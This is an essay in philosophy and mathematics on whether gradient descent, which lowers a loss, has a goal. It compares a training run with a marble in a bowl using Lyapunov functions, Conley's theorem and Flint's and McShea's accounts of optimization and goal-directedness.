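# Whether Descending a Loss Is Enough for Having a Goal

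## What gradient descent does and why it is called goal-seeking

Gradient descent is a method for finding a low point of a function by taking many small steps downhill. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy invented it in 1847 to approximate the orbits of stars, according to *Gradient Descent*, an introduction for students of machine learning. Today it is best known for training neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. In this use, the function measures a network's errors, and training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce them.

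People who work on such methods often describe them in terms of purpose. Faury and Vasile (2018), in *Rover Descent*, call the optimizer an agent that "attempts to reach the lowest point on the surface". The optimization researchers Michael Ferris and Stephen Wright describe balls in the same way. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, they write that balls come to rest in valleys because they "seek a state of optimal potential energy".

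Few readers will take the remark about balls literally, which casts some doubt on the remark about optimizers. Almost any system with friction lowers some quantity as it settles. If lowering a quantity were enough for having a goal, a falling rock would have one too. This is the triviality objection to describing gradient descent as having a goal, and the answers to it differ over what a goal is.

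### The update rule

A neural network contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which fix what output it gives for each input. Write θ for the whole list. The loss, L(θ), is a single number computed from the network's errors on its training data: high when the outputs are far from the desired ones, low when they are close. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent goes the opposite way:

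θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old θ. The number η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a single parameter x has the loss L(x) = x², whose slope is 2x, and starts at x = 3 with η = 0.1. The loss is 9 and the slope is 6, so the first step takes x to 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, where the loss is 5.76. The slope there is 4.8, so the second step takes x to 2.4 − 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.92, where the loss is about 3.69. Each further step multiplies x by 0.8, so x approaches the minimum at 0, and the updates shrink with the slope. Each update is calculated from the slope at the current x, without using the location of the minimum.

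Why step along the gradient rather than in some other direction? Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, derive the rule from a small optimization problem. Suppose that a step Δθ should lower the loss as much as possible, but that large steps carry a penalty, since the slope is a good guide only near the current point. The loss after a short step is roughly L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δθ. With the penalty added, the quantity to minimize is

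‖Δθ‖²/2η + L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δθ

and setting its derivative to zero gives Δθ = −η∇L(θ), which is gradient descent. In the example above the expression is 5(Δx)² + 9 + 6Δx, and it is smallest at Δx = −0.6, the step from 3 to 2.4. So each step is the best one available, in an exact but short-sighted sense. Vastola and colleagues call the single-step view myopic, because the best next step can lead into a shallow valley when a deeper one lies past the next ridge.

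Gradient descent "reliably" lowers the loss only in the sense that, in ordinary training with a sensible learning rate, the loss tends to fall over many steps. A single step can raise it. With η = 1.1, the first step in the example overshoots from 3 to −3.6, and the loss rises from 9 to 12.96. Engineers also usually estimate the slope from a small batch of examples, and a step that lowers the loss on the batch can raise it on the full data set. In gradient flow, the idealized version with infinitely small steps and exact slopes, the loss never rises.

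### A marble in a bowl

The vocabulary for comparing a training run with a rock comes from dynamical systems theory. A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule for how each state changes over time. For a marble in a bowl, the state is its position and velocity, and the rule is Newtonian mechanics.

Friction makes the marble a dissipative system, meaning that it loses usable energy as heat until it lies still at the bottom. That resting state is an attractor, a state (or set of states) that the system approaches and then stays in or near. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead there, which for the marble means any position inside the rim, at any speed too low to carry it out. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, states that dissipation implies attraction and that information about the starting state disappears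 along the way. For example, the marble's resting state doesn't show which side it came from. Without friction, the marble would roll back and forth forever, and the bowl would have no attractor.

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises as the system runs and that falls until the system settles. The marble's total energy, the energy of motion plus the energy of height, qualifies, but its height alone does not, because the marble rolls through the bottom and some way up the other side. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, works out the same case for a pendulum with friction, whose energy changes at a rate equal to minus the friction coefficient times the square of its angular speed. This rate is never positive. It is zero for an instant at the top of each swing, and then the pendulum starts losing energy again. Given such a function, one can use standard theorems to prove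 where the system ends up.

A training run fits these definitions. In the simplest case, its state is the parameter list θ and its rule is the update. For L(x) = x², the attractor is x = 0, and the basin is the whole number line as long as η is below 1. The loss is the obvious Lyapunov function for gradient flow, and *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow* (2023) uses it that way for a small linear network. Wilson writes in *Lyapunov Arguments in Optimization* that essentially every convergence proof for an optimization algorithm presents a Lyapunov function and shows that it decreases.

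Gradient descent is even more like the marble if the bowl is full of honey, because inertia then hardly matters and the marble creeps downhill at a speed set by the slope. Vastola and colleagues draw the same parallel, using a particle that moves through a potential proportional to the loss. When friction is high, the particle's motion reduces to gradient descent.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a computer version of nudging the marble. A few lines of code find the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from 1.0 with a learning rate of 0.001. If a programmer overwrites the current estimate while the code is running, the following steps pull it back, and the final answer is the same. Most software would crash or return a wrong result if its data were changed this way. Flint's description doesn't mention that the program recovers only if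 the new value is within a limited region, the basin of attraction of √2. Overwriting the estimate with −1 sends the program to the other minimum, −√2. Overwriting it with 30 makes the next step overshoot to about −78, and the numbers then grow without end.

### Lowering, aiming and being an agent

The sentence "gradient descent tries to lower the loss" can be read as three different claims. The weakest is that the process lowers the loss, which anyone can check by plotting the loss during training. A stronger claim is that the process has the goal of lowering the loss, meaning that it behaves as it does for the sake of that outcome. The strongest is that the process is an agent, a system that acts on its own behalf.

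According to Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the claim about a goal should add to the claim about the plot by helping to predict behavior in new circumstances. Shah compares two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible continuations of the game, and the other looks up its move in a stored table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, as if it had been trying to win all along, while the table loses to almost anyone.

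By this standard, the case for calling gradient descent goal-seeking is less clear than it first appears. Someone who says that a training run "wants" a low loss will correctly predict that it recovers after its parameters are disturbed, but the update rule already gives that prediction, along with the cases where recovery fails. The goal is also hard to identify. A run on x² lowers x², but it also lowers x⁴ and brings x to zero, and its behavior on that function does not show which of these is the aim. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, regards this as the basic problem with inferring goals from behavior, in organisms as much as in marbles.

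Being an agent usually takes more than having a goal. *Discovering Agents* (2022) collects rival definitions, from behavior that adapts to achieve an objective to a list that includes self-awareness, planning and flexibility. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats goal-directedness as one requirement among several. Flint, for example, does not count a tree as a goal-directed agent, although it grows towards its full size despite losing branches. The terminology is still unsettled, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something for mathematicians to work towards.

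Writers can easily slip from one of the stronger claims to another in ordinary technical prose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) write of a gradient descent process "with the goal of creating a model" for some task, but soon explain that they think of it as a straightforward algorithm and not as an intelligent agent. The two statements are consistent only because having a goal in this loose sense does not imply agency.

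The same work distinguishes the process that trains a model from the model it produces. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this distinction by including in a training algorithm a map that takes an initial agent and a data set and returns an agent. The map and the agent it returns are different objects, and a goal of one need not be a goal of the other. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Training scores the program on reaching doors, but the finished program might head for doors or for anything red, and its training scores would be the same either way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise describes the goals of a deployed AI agent as generalizations from its training data, rewards, prompts and surroundings.

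A chatbot could therefore have goals even if the run that trained it had none, just as evolution plans nothing but produced people who plan their careers. A training run could also have a goal and produce a chatbot without any. The triviality objection is about the training run, so evidence about the goals or plans of finished models doesn't directly bear on it.

### The argument and the rock

Stated in steps, the case for ascribing a goal to training is short:

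1. A training run that uses gradient descent reliably lowers the loss.
2. Whatever reliably lowers a quantity has the goal of lowering it.
3. So the training run has the goal of lowering the loss.

Calling the run an agent as well requires the premise that anything with a goal is an agent, and the definitions above give little support for that premise.

The first premise is true, given the earlier qualifications about step size and noise. The argument depends mainly on the second, which people rarely state. Part of its appeal may come from the way engineers talk about the loss. The thesis chapter *Gradient descent*, for instance, introduces the loss as a function that "defines a goal". The most natural reading is that the goal belongs to the person who chose the function. Similarly, a potter could shape a bowl so that marbles always end up on a painted dot, but the potter's plan would not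 give the marbles an aim.

An objector to the argument replaces the training run with a rock. A rock that tumbles down a hillside and comes to rest has lowered its energy, and rocks on hillsides do this dependably. By the second premise, the rock had the goal of lowering its energy. The objector calls this absurd and concludes that the premise is false. Stressing the word "reliably" does not help, because a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push.

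In *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?*, Caticha, Cesar and Vicente (2015) simulate people who adjust their moral opinions by a rule that amounts to gradient descent on a quantity that could be read as a cost, or as the pain of disagreeing with others. The same rule can be described without mentioning a cost, as a set of weight changes scaled by how surprising each opinion is. Caticha and colleagues note that a falling rock also follows a path that decreases potential energy, and nobody thinks it is motivated to do so: "The motivation lies in our third person description."

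If rocks have no goals, the reply refutes the second premise, and the argument that depends on it fails. But the reply does not show that training runs lack goals. Similarly, four-legged tables show that having four legs does not make something a horse, but they do not show that a given four-legged animal is not a horse. A training run might have a goal because of some feature it shares with animals but not with rocks.

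Most parties to the debate feel sure that an animal looking for food is pursuing something and that a marble in a bowl, which Okasha lists as a "pseudo-case", is not. Training runs lie somewhere between these, as does a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

One answer to the objection is to grant the marble a goal in some very low degree. Flint comes close to this by ranking a ball in a valley as a weak case of optimization. Another answer is to add a condition that marbles fail. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Heylighen does this by equating goal-directedness with convergence to an attractor, but only in systems far from equilibrium. A third answer is to deny that there is a fact of the matter, as Marvin Minsky did in *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). He called it futile to ask whether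 machines "really" want anything, because the distinction exists only in an observer's mind.

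## The triviality objection and the mathematics behind it

The triviality objection assumes that nearly every system with friction lowers some quantity. Mathematicians have proved theorems close to this claim, but the conditions on those theorems affect how much the objection can show. Even for a ball, naming the quantity that decreases takes some care.

### What falls when a ball rolls

McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, give the equations for a particle that moves along a line with friction. Let x be its position, v its velocity and f(x) its potential energy, which for a ball in a valley is proportional to the height of the ground. For a ball of unit mass,

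x′ = v

v′ = −f′(x) − αv

Here x′ and v′ are rates of change over time, f′(x) is the slope of f, and α is the friction coefficient. The total energy, ½v² + f(x), changes at the rate −αv², so friction lowers it even while the ball rolls uphill.

A rock falling in a vacuum loses height, but its total energy stays the same until it lands, because its potential energy becomes kinetic energy. A rock thrown upward in a vacuum gains height at first, but its upward velocity drops by about 9.8 meters per second every second, both on the way up and on the way down. Nobody would suggest that the rock aims to reduce its upward velocity.

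McLachlan and colleagues also distinguish weak Lyapunov functions, which may stop falling while the system is still changing, from strong ones, which fall whenever the state changes. Other mathematicians usually call the strong ones strict. The ball's energy is only a weak Lyapunov function, because it momentarily stops falling at the top of each swing.

### Conley's theorem

In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley published a result about descent that applies to every continuous flow on a compact metric space. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) calls it the Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems. A continuous flow is a rule that gives the state at every earlier and later time, without jumps. When a state is a finite list of numbers, "compact" means that the set of possible states is bounded and includes its own edges. For any such system, there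 is a continuous function of the state that falls along every path outside the "chain recurrent" states and stays constant along paths within them.

A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it through a finite series of runs, each lasting at least some time T and followed by a nudge smaller than some distance ε, however large T is and however small ε is. Resting states and states on cycles are chain recurrent, but a marble's state halfway down the side of a bowl is not, because tiny nudges can't lift the marble back up. The chain recurrent states form separate components, each made up of states that can reach one another through such runs and nudges. Conley's function is constant on each component and takes a different value on each one.

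Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the system x′ = sin x on the interval from 0 to π. The endpoints are at rest, and every other state moves away from 0 and towards π. As it moves, cos x falls at the rate sin²x.

Here someone could guess the function. In general, Conley built it from the system's behavior, roughly as follows. Take an attractor A and its repeller A*, the set of states whose paths never approach A. Give each state x the number

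ℓ(x) = d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, A*))

where d is distance, so that ℓ is 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller. This number might rise for a while along a path, so replace it with the highest value that it will take from now on. The new number can't rise, but it can stay level. A weighted average of it over the whole future path, with weights that shrink exponentially, falls strictly all the way from the repeller to the attractor. If the system has several attractors, or even an infinite list of them, add up their functions with weights 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on.

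The value of this function at a state depends on everything the system will do afterwards. Writing the function down requires already knowing where the paths lead, so it can't help predict them. This is good evidence for the triviality objection, since it shows that a descending quantity can be constructed for almost any behavior that settles.

The theorem has limits, because no quantity can keep falling around a cycle. If a quantity never rises and the system returns to an earlier state, the quantity must have stayed constant in between. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. In steady weather, the room warms and cools in a loop, so no function of the temperature and the switch position can keep falling. Many people would still call a thermostat more purposeful than a marble. If they are right, a system can have a goal without continually descending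 anything.

Conley's function also doesn't decrease in a bounded system that preserves volume. If we follow a small block of starting states, friction shrinks the block towards an attractor. Frictionless motion, which Hamiltonian mechanics describes, can change the block's shape but not its volume. This is Liouville's theorem, which *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon* uses to argue that no device can reliably drive a gas away from equilibrium. *On Homoclinic points, Recurrences and Chain recurrences of volume-preserving diffeomorphisms without genericity* (2009) proves that if a smooth, reversible, volume-preserving rule keeps every path bounded, it has no attractors and every state is chain recurrent. This isn't true in general if paths are unbounded. For example, the motion of a rock that falls forever also preserves volume, but the rock's upward velocity always decreases.

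Volume preservation also shows that whether a system is dissipative depends on what one counts as part of its state. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* points out that the laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so different starting states always lead to different final states. A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl appears to break this rule only because describing it by its position and velocity leaves out the molecules of the bowl and the air. In a full description, the motion of those molecules would still depend on which side the marble came from.

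Even when Conley's function is constant, another function can still fall along a system's paths. Bernardi and colleagues describe a circle on which one arc is at rest while every other point moves clockwise. Small nudges can carry a state across the resting arc, so every state is chain recurrent and Conley's function is constant. But another function falls along the moving part and rises again across the resting arc, which no path crosses. In the same year as Conley's theorem, Robert Easton proposed a stricter definition of chain recurrence that handles this case by requiring the sum of all the nudges to be small.

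The result is simpler for a single stable resting state. If the rule of motion is continuously differentiable, and paths that start near the resting state stay near it and converge to it, then a strict Lyapunov function exists in some neighborhood of that state, by a theorem set out on the website Androma. The theorem applies to the marble at the bottom of its bowl, even though the marble's energy is only a weak Lyapunov function.

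The objection's premise therefore holds in a restricted form. A system with friction that stays in a bounded region lowers some quantity on its way to its recurrent states, but it may stop lowering that quantity once it reaches them.

### Steepest descent under a chosen metric

Which way down is steepest depends on how one measures distance, because "steepest" means the greatest drop per unit of distance. This weakens the reply that gradient descent does more than lower the loss because it follows the gradient, the steepest way down, while a tumbling rock often takes a less direct route. A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles that can vary from place to place. Under the ordinary metric, steepest descent crosses a function's contour lines at right angles. If a system crosses them at a slant on its way down, one can choose a metric under which that slant counts as a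 right angle.

In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) consider a system u′ = −F(u), where F is a continuous vector field (an arrow at every state) on a manifold (a smooth space such as a surface or its higher-dimensional counterpart). They prove that if a continuously differentiable function E strictly decreases as the system moves, wherever F is not zero, then there is a metric on the set of non-resting states for which F is exactly the gradient of E.

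Bárta's later paper, *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proves that the metric usually cannot be extended to a resting state if paths spiral into it. More exactly, if the linear approximation to the motion at the resting state is invertible and has a non-real eigenvalue, no such metric exists around that state for any twice continuously differentiable Lyapunov function. This is because the metric and the curvature of E would have to combine into a matrix with only real eigenvalues.

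One of Bárta's examples is, apart from a change of sign, a ball in a parabolic valley with x′ = v and v′ = −2x − 2v. The theorem applies to the function 2x² + v² + εxv, which is twice the ball's energy plus a small correction, because this function falls strictly away from equilibrium if ε is positive and small enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the energy itself, which stops falling for an instant at each turning point. Away from equilibrium, the ball is therefore taking the steepest way down the corrected function, even as it climbs the far side of the valley. Hardly anyone would have thought of this function as the ball's aim.

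Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, apply similar mathematics to learning. They call a learning rule effective if it lowers a loss over some window of time, and they show that a wide class of effective rules can take the form of natural gradient descent:

θ′ = −M⁻¹∇L(θ)

M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that represents the metric. If M is the identity matrix, the formula is ordinary gradient flow.

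To find M, write g for the actual update and d for the downhill direction −∇L. The loss falls if d·g is positive, that is, if g points less than 90 degrees away from d. In that case the matrix

M = ddᵀ/(d·g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g, turns g into d. Shoji and colleagues prove that every suitable M has this form. If g is exactly perpendicular to d, the loss is momentarily level and no M exists.

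This argument covers every continuous-time rule with a differentiable loss that keeps falling. If the loss sometimes rises but is always lower after a window of length m, the result applies to its average over the next m units of time. For updates in separate steps, the loss must be twice continuously differentiable and fall at every step, and the learning rate must be below a limit that depends on the curvature. With larger steps, Shoji and colleagues obtain only a similar formula with a "discrete gradient", which need not be the gradient of any loss. For random updates, the loss must fall on average, and the result describes the average update when the steps are small enough. They conjecture that any series of updates that improves a loss overall has the natural gradient form.

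They also try the construction on feedback alignment, a training method that sends error signals back through a network by fixed random connections instead of calculating the true gradient. When the network is trained to recognize handwritten digits, the loss rises at some steps but falls on average, and they calculate the metric that relates these updates to ordinary gradient descent.

Shoji and colleagues take their results to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. However, the proof never assumes that θ belongs to something that learns. It would work just as well if θ were the temperature of a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature. If any metric is allowed, following a gradient is barely more demanding than lowering a quantity, so it can't be what distinguishes a training run from cooling coffee.

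### Two functions that fall together

Consider a system with two variables:

x′ = −x + y

y′ = −x − y

Its paths spiral clockwise into (0, 0). Along any path, x² + y² changes at the rate

2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²)

which is negative everywhere except at (0, 0). The function x² + 3y² changes at the rate

2x(−x + y) + 6y(−x − y) = −2(x + y)² − 4y²

which is also negative everywhere except at (0, 0). Both are strict Lyapunov functions, so by the theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová the system follows the gradient of each one under a suitable metric, away from the resting state.

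The functions x² + y² and x² + 3y² order the states (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) differently. Both functions are 1 at (1, 0), but at (0, 0.8) the first is 0.64 and the second is 1.92. So (0, 0.8) is the better state for a system trying to lower the first function, while (1, 0) is better if it is trying to lower the second. Watching the system cannot show which state is better, because descent only fixes the order of states along a path, where later ones must be lower, and neither of these states lies on the path from the other.

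This ambiguity is deeper than the one between x² and x⁴, which always rank states in the same order. It is also not limited to this example. For any stable linear system x′ = Ax, where x now stands for the whole list of variables, one can pick any symmetric, positive definite matrix Q and solve PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. The function xᵀPx then falls at the rate xᵀQx. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, prove something similar for nonlinear systems. On any compact set of states outside the chain recurrent set, one can choose in advance how fast the function falls at each state, and a smooth enough function with those rates exists.

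Perhaps the best candidate is the function that needs the least distorted metric. Shoji and colleagues measure distortion by the ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and show that the lowest possible ratio depends only on the angle between the update and the ordinary downhill direction. For x² + y², the angle is 45 degrees at every state, which gives a ratio of about 5.8. For x² + 3y², it reaches about 72 degrees at (1, −1), where the ratio is about 38. This favors x² + y², but changing the units of y changes the angles, so the preference partly reflects how the observer describes the system.

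Another reply is that both functions are lowest at (0, 0), so the goal is to reach that state and the functions only describe the approach. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, models goal-directed control in much this way. He labels one state "desired" and represents perfect control by a map that sends every state to it. In a more elaborate version, goals depend on the system's past, but a system that reaches its goal still stays there, reflecting the idea "that a goal-state is an attractor". Butterfield acknowledges that this leaves out how a real controller compares its present state with its goal. The map would be the same if nobody desired anything, and it would describe equally well a bowl in which every marble rolls to the bottom.

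Exact gradient flow has the same ambiguity if one considers only which functions decrease along its paths. For the loss x² + y², the equations are x′ = −2x and y′ = −2y, and x² + cy² decreases along every path for every positive c. One can single out the loss only by fixing the metric beforehand. Under the ordinary metric, the equation θ′ = −∇L determines L up to a constant. The spiraling system is not the gradient flow of any function under that metric, because x′ increases with y while y′ decreases with x, and in a gradient flow those two rates of change would be equal.

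### The weak and strong forms of the objection

The triviality objection has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that we can always find, after the fact, some function that decreases as a system runs, so the claim that the system is lowering something has almost no content. This resembles the complaint that any behavior maximizes some utility function.

Naming the function in advance answers the objection. Someone who predicted that x² + 6y² would fall in the spiraling system would be wrong, because it rises at (12, −5). An engineer writes down the loss before a training run begins, and the prediction that this loss will fall could be wrong. It often is, for example when the learning rate is too high.

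Naming the function also makes the claim about steepest descent more demanding. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, work out when a given flow follows the gradient of a given function under some smooth metric, including at the flow's resting states. In the simplest case, the function's only critical point is its minimum. The flow must be at rest there, and the function must fall along the flow everywhere else. Near the minimum, the linear approximation to the flow must also be symmetric and positive when measured by the function's curvature. Their theorem also assumes that the curvature is nondegenerate and that the flow and the function are sufficiently smooth. In the spiraling system, x² + y² meets the requirements about falling and resting but not the one about symmetry.

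Brooks and Maas also discuss Markov chains, systems that jump at random between a finite number of states. If every state can eventually lead to every other, the probabilities of being in each state approach a fixed long-run pattern, and the relative entropy, a measure of their distance from that pattern, falls. Yet the probabilities follow the gradient of relative entropy under some metric only if the chain satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the long run it jumps from any state A to any state B as often as from B to A. A chain that tends to circle through three states in one direction lowers the relative entropy without following its gradient under any metric. So once the function is specified, saying that a system follows that function's gradient is a substantial claim, because it is false of some systems that settle.

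A training run on a named loss can pass this test, but so can a ball, and this is the strong form of the objection. Return to the ball with friction, and let its potential energy be L(x). If α is large, friction almost at once brings the velocity to the value at which it balances the slope, v = −L′(x)/α. From then on, the motion is very nearly

x′ = −(1/α)L′(x)

which is gradient flow on L, with 1/α setting the pace. For L(x) = x² and α = 20, a ball released from rest at x = 3 is at about 1.104 after ten units of time. Gradient flow from the same point, at the same pace, gives 1.104 too.

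A real surface in the shape of L requires a small correction where it is steep, because the ball covers vertical as well as horizontal distance. In one dimension, with suitable units, its horizontal speed is lower by a factor of 1 + L′(x)². The ball still follows steepest descent on L, with distances measured along the surface, so this is natural gradient descent in the sense of Shoji and colleagues. The argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it also applies to a neural network, which has far more than one or two parameters.

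Choosing L in advance does not distinguish the engineer's system from the ball. A carpenter could carve the surface to match L before anyone releases the ball, and then correctly predict that the ball will lower L. If someone pushes the ball or overwrites the parameters, the two systems recover from exactly the same displacements, because both follow the same equation, which determines the basins of attraction.

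Real training runs take finite, noisy steps, which might matter, but the original argument relied only on the loss falling reliably, and the ball matches the idealized run in that respect. So if obeying θ′ = −∇L(θ) is enough for having the goal of lowering L, the heavily damped ball has that goal too. Anyone who attributes the goal to the training run must then either attribute it to the ball as well or find a difference outside the equation, such as how each system produces its motion or how it came to exist.

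## The view that descent is goal-directedness in a low degree

A ball rolling through honey can obey the same equation as a training run, so one could say that both have goals, but that the ball has one only to a very low degree. Few people would agree that a ball wants to reach the bottom of a bowl, but more might agree that it has a little of something that animals have a lot of. A defender of this view needs to identify a property that balls share with animals and a way to measure how much of it each has.

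### Optimizing systems

Flint proposes such a property in *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system has to include everything that takes part in this process. One of Flint's examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with materials, a blueprint and enough food. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint.

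Flint contrasts this definition with an earlier one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky starts with an agent that prefers some outcomes to others, and measures its optimization power by how unlikely it was that an equally good outcome would arise spontaneously. His definition assumes that the agent has preferences, so it can't help decide whether a ball has any. Flint's definition requires only a target and a tendency to return to it.

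Flint also drops the question of which part of a system does the optimizing. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, since nobody earns much without a liver. Flint thinks this question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that the liver does not optimize income, although it does optimize other things. On Flint's approach, the whole computer that carries out a training run would be the candidate for having a goal, not the update rule alone.

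One of the three ways Flint compares optimizing systems is by their robustness, meaning how many ways one can disturb a system, and how far, without changing where it ends up. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom after a change to its position or speed, but a cube in its place would not. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint sees a continuous series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, and therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree.

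Duality is how clearly one can separate the thing that optimizes from the thing it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to tell apart, and the system tolerates changes to the ball much better than changes to the robot, which a single cut wire might disable. A tree has no such division. It can grow back even after losing its trunk, and Flint argues that no single part of it, including its DNA, optimizes the rest. Flint later agreed with a reader that duality is a poor sign of AI, because a well-built AI might also survive damage to its own servers.

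A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target without making it less effective. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No change that small would redirect a ball in an ordinary valley. Flint places the tree between the two, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells.

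Some systems fail the definition altogether. Filan had pointed out that certain definitions would absurdly make a bottle cap an optimizer, since it confines water to a small space. Flint excludes the cap because the water in a closed bottle merely stays where it is, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back. A satellite fails because a push puts it into a new orbit, where it remains. (Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby paths, but an ideal orbit attracts nothing, so the first verdict is the right one.)

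Flint also excludes a billiard table, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. This is hard to defend, because Flint allows a pruned tree to end up with different branches, since many shapes count as fully grown. Many arrangements of billiard balls also count as being at rest, and friction brings the table to one of them after any push. If a configuration includes the balls' speeds, the resting ones are a tiny fraction of all configurations. The table therefore seems to be an optimizing system with stillness as its target.

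A thermostat fits Flint's definition more easily than it fits the idea of descent, because the definition allows a target set that the system cycles through. Here the target set is the cycle of states between 19 and 21 degrees, and the basin includes states where the room is much colder.

Flint says that the ball shows a weak degree of optimization, but not that it is an agent or has a goal. Flint treats agents as a smaller class of optimizing systems that includes the robot but not the tree, and a later review of the essay adds that an agent must also learn. The Dovetail group, which researches the theory of agents, takes a similar position in *Defining optimization*. It acknowledges that most definitions count any path towards an attractor as optimization, even though people usually mean something more surprising or impressive. The group chooses to "bite this bullet" and describes agents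 as the more interesting class of optimizers. Neither position implies that the ball has a goal in a low degree unless optimizing and having a goal differ only in amount.

### Steering by a larger field

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock, who write about purpose in biology, call the ball goal-directed. Their account, field theory, starts from two signs of goal-directed behavior: persistence, which is getting back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is finding the course from different starting points. According to *Teleology*, an introduction to the theory, both come from the same physical arrangement, in which a small thing moves inside a larger field that steers it wherever it goes. A homing torpedo, for example, follows the sound that spreads out from a ship. The goal doesn't have to act backwards from the future, because the field already surrounds the torpedo.

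Dung beetles show the different roles of the field and the thing it steers. A beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe experiments in which researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines. The beetle's nervous system moves its legs, but the information about direction comes from the sky. The theory's fields include more than the fields of physics. The sloping bank of a lake counts as one because it directs rain into the lake from wherever the rain lands.

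A ball in a bowl therefore counts as goal-directed, because gravity and the bowl steer it. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain why it only barely counts by counting levels. The ball is a uniform object inside one field, while a beetle has parts that steer smaller parts, which in turn steer even smaller ones. The beetle also has several such systems side by side, for tasks such as avoiding obstacles, responding to smells and repairing tissue. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, uses another scale, on which a thing is more goal-directed the more it can stray from its course and return. A rock falling down a well ranks below the ball on this scale because it can hardly stray at all.

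The two scales could rank systems differently. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after any push that doesn't knock it out, whereas a bacterium swimming towards food makes progress only on average. The bacterium has far more levels than the marble, but it is less clear that it recovers better.

Babcock suggests that people refuse to call the ball goal-directed largely because they understand gravity. Suppose biologists discovered a law that predicted the movements of bacteria almost perfectly. Bacteria would then seem more like falling rocks, but they would still find food from many starting points and recover from disturbances, so they would be just as goal-directed as before. This is a good reason not to stop attributing a goal to something merely because a simple law explains its behavior, but it doesn't show that the ball had a goal to begin with.

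A second argument appeals to continuity. Living things developed from non-living matter, and McShea and Babcock challenge those who restrict goals to living things to explain why goals appeared at the same moment as life. Flint makes a similar point with the series from the ball to the robot. But a property found at one end of a gradual series need not extend to the other. For example, a heap of sand can be built grain by grain, but a single grain is not a heap, even in a low degree.

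Counting the ball as goal-directed also broadens the concept. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, from whom McShea took the two signs, complained that a concept of goal-directedness this broad would become superfluous. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea answer a related charge, that almost anything can be a field, by saying that the concept is no more permissive than that of a mechanism, which scientists find useful. But a biologist who calls something a mechanism goes on to describe its parts. Calling the ball goal-directed needs to add something comparable, since gravity and the shape of the bowl already explain its motion.

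Field theory distinguishes agency from goal-directedness by where the control comes from. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one dragged out by a strong current and the other swimming out to escape some noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer is acting as an agent, because the fields that control the movement, such as the brain state of wanting quiet, are inside the swimmer. Likewise, a bacterium is an agent because it controls the flagellum that propels it, but a rock in a well is not, because it controls no part of itself.

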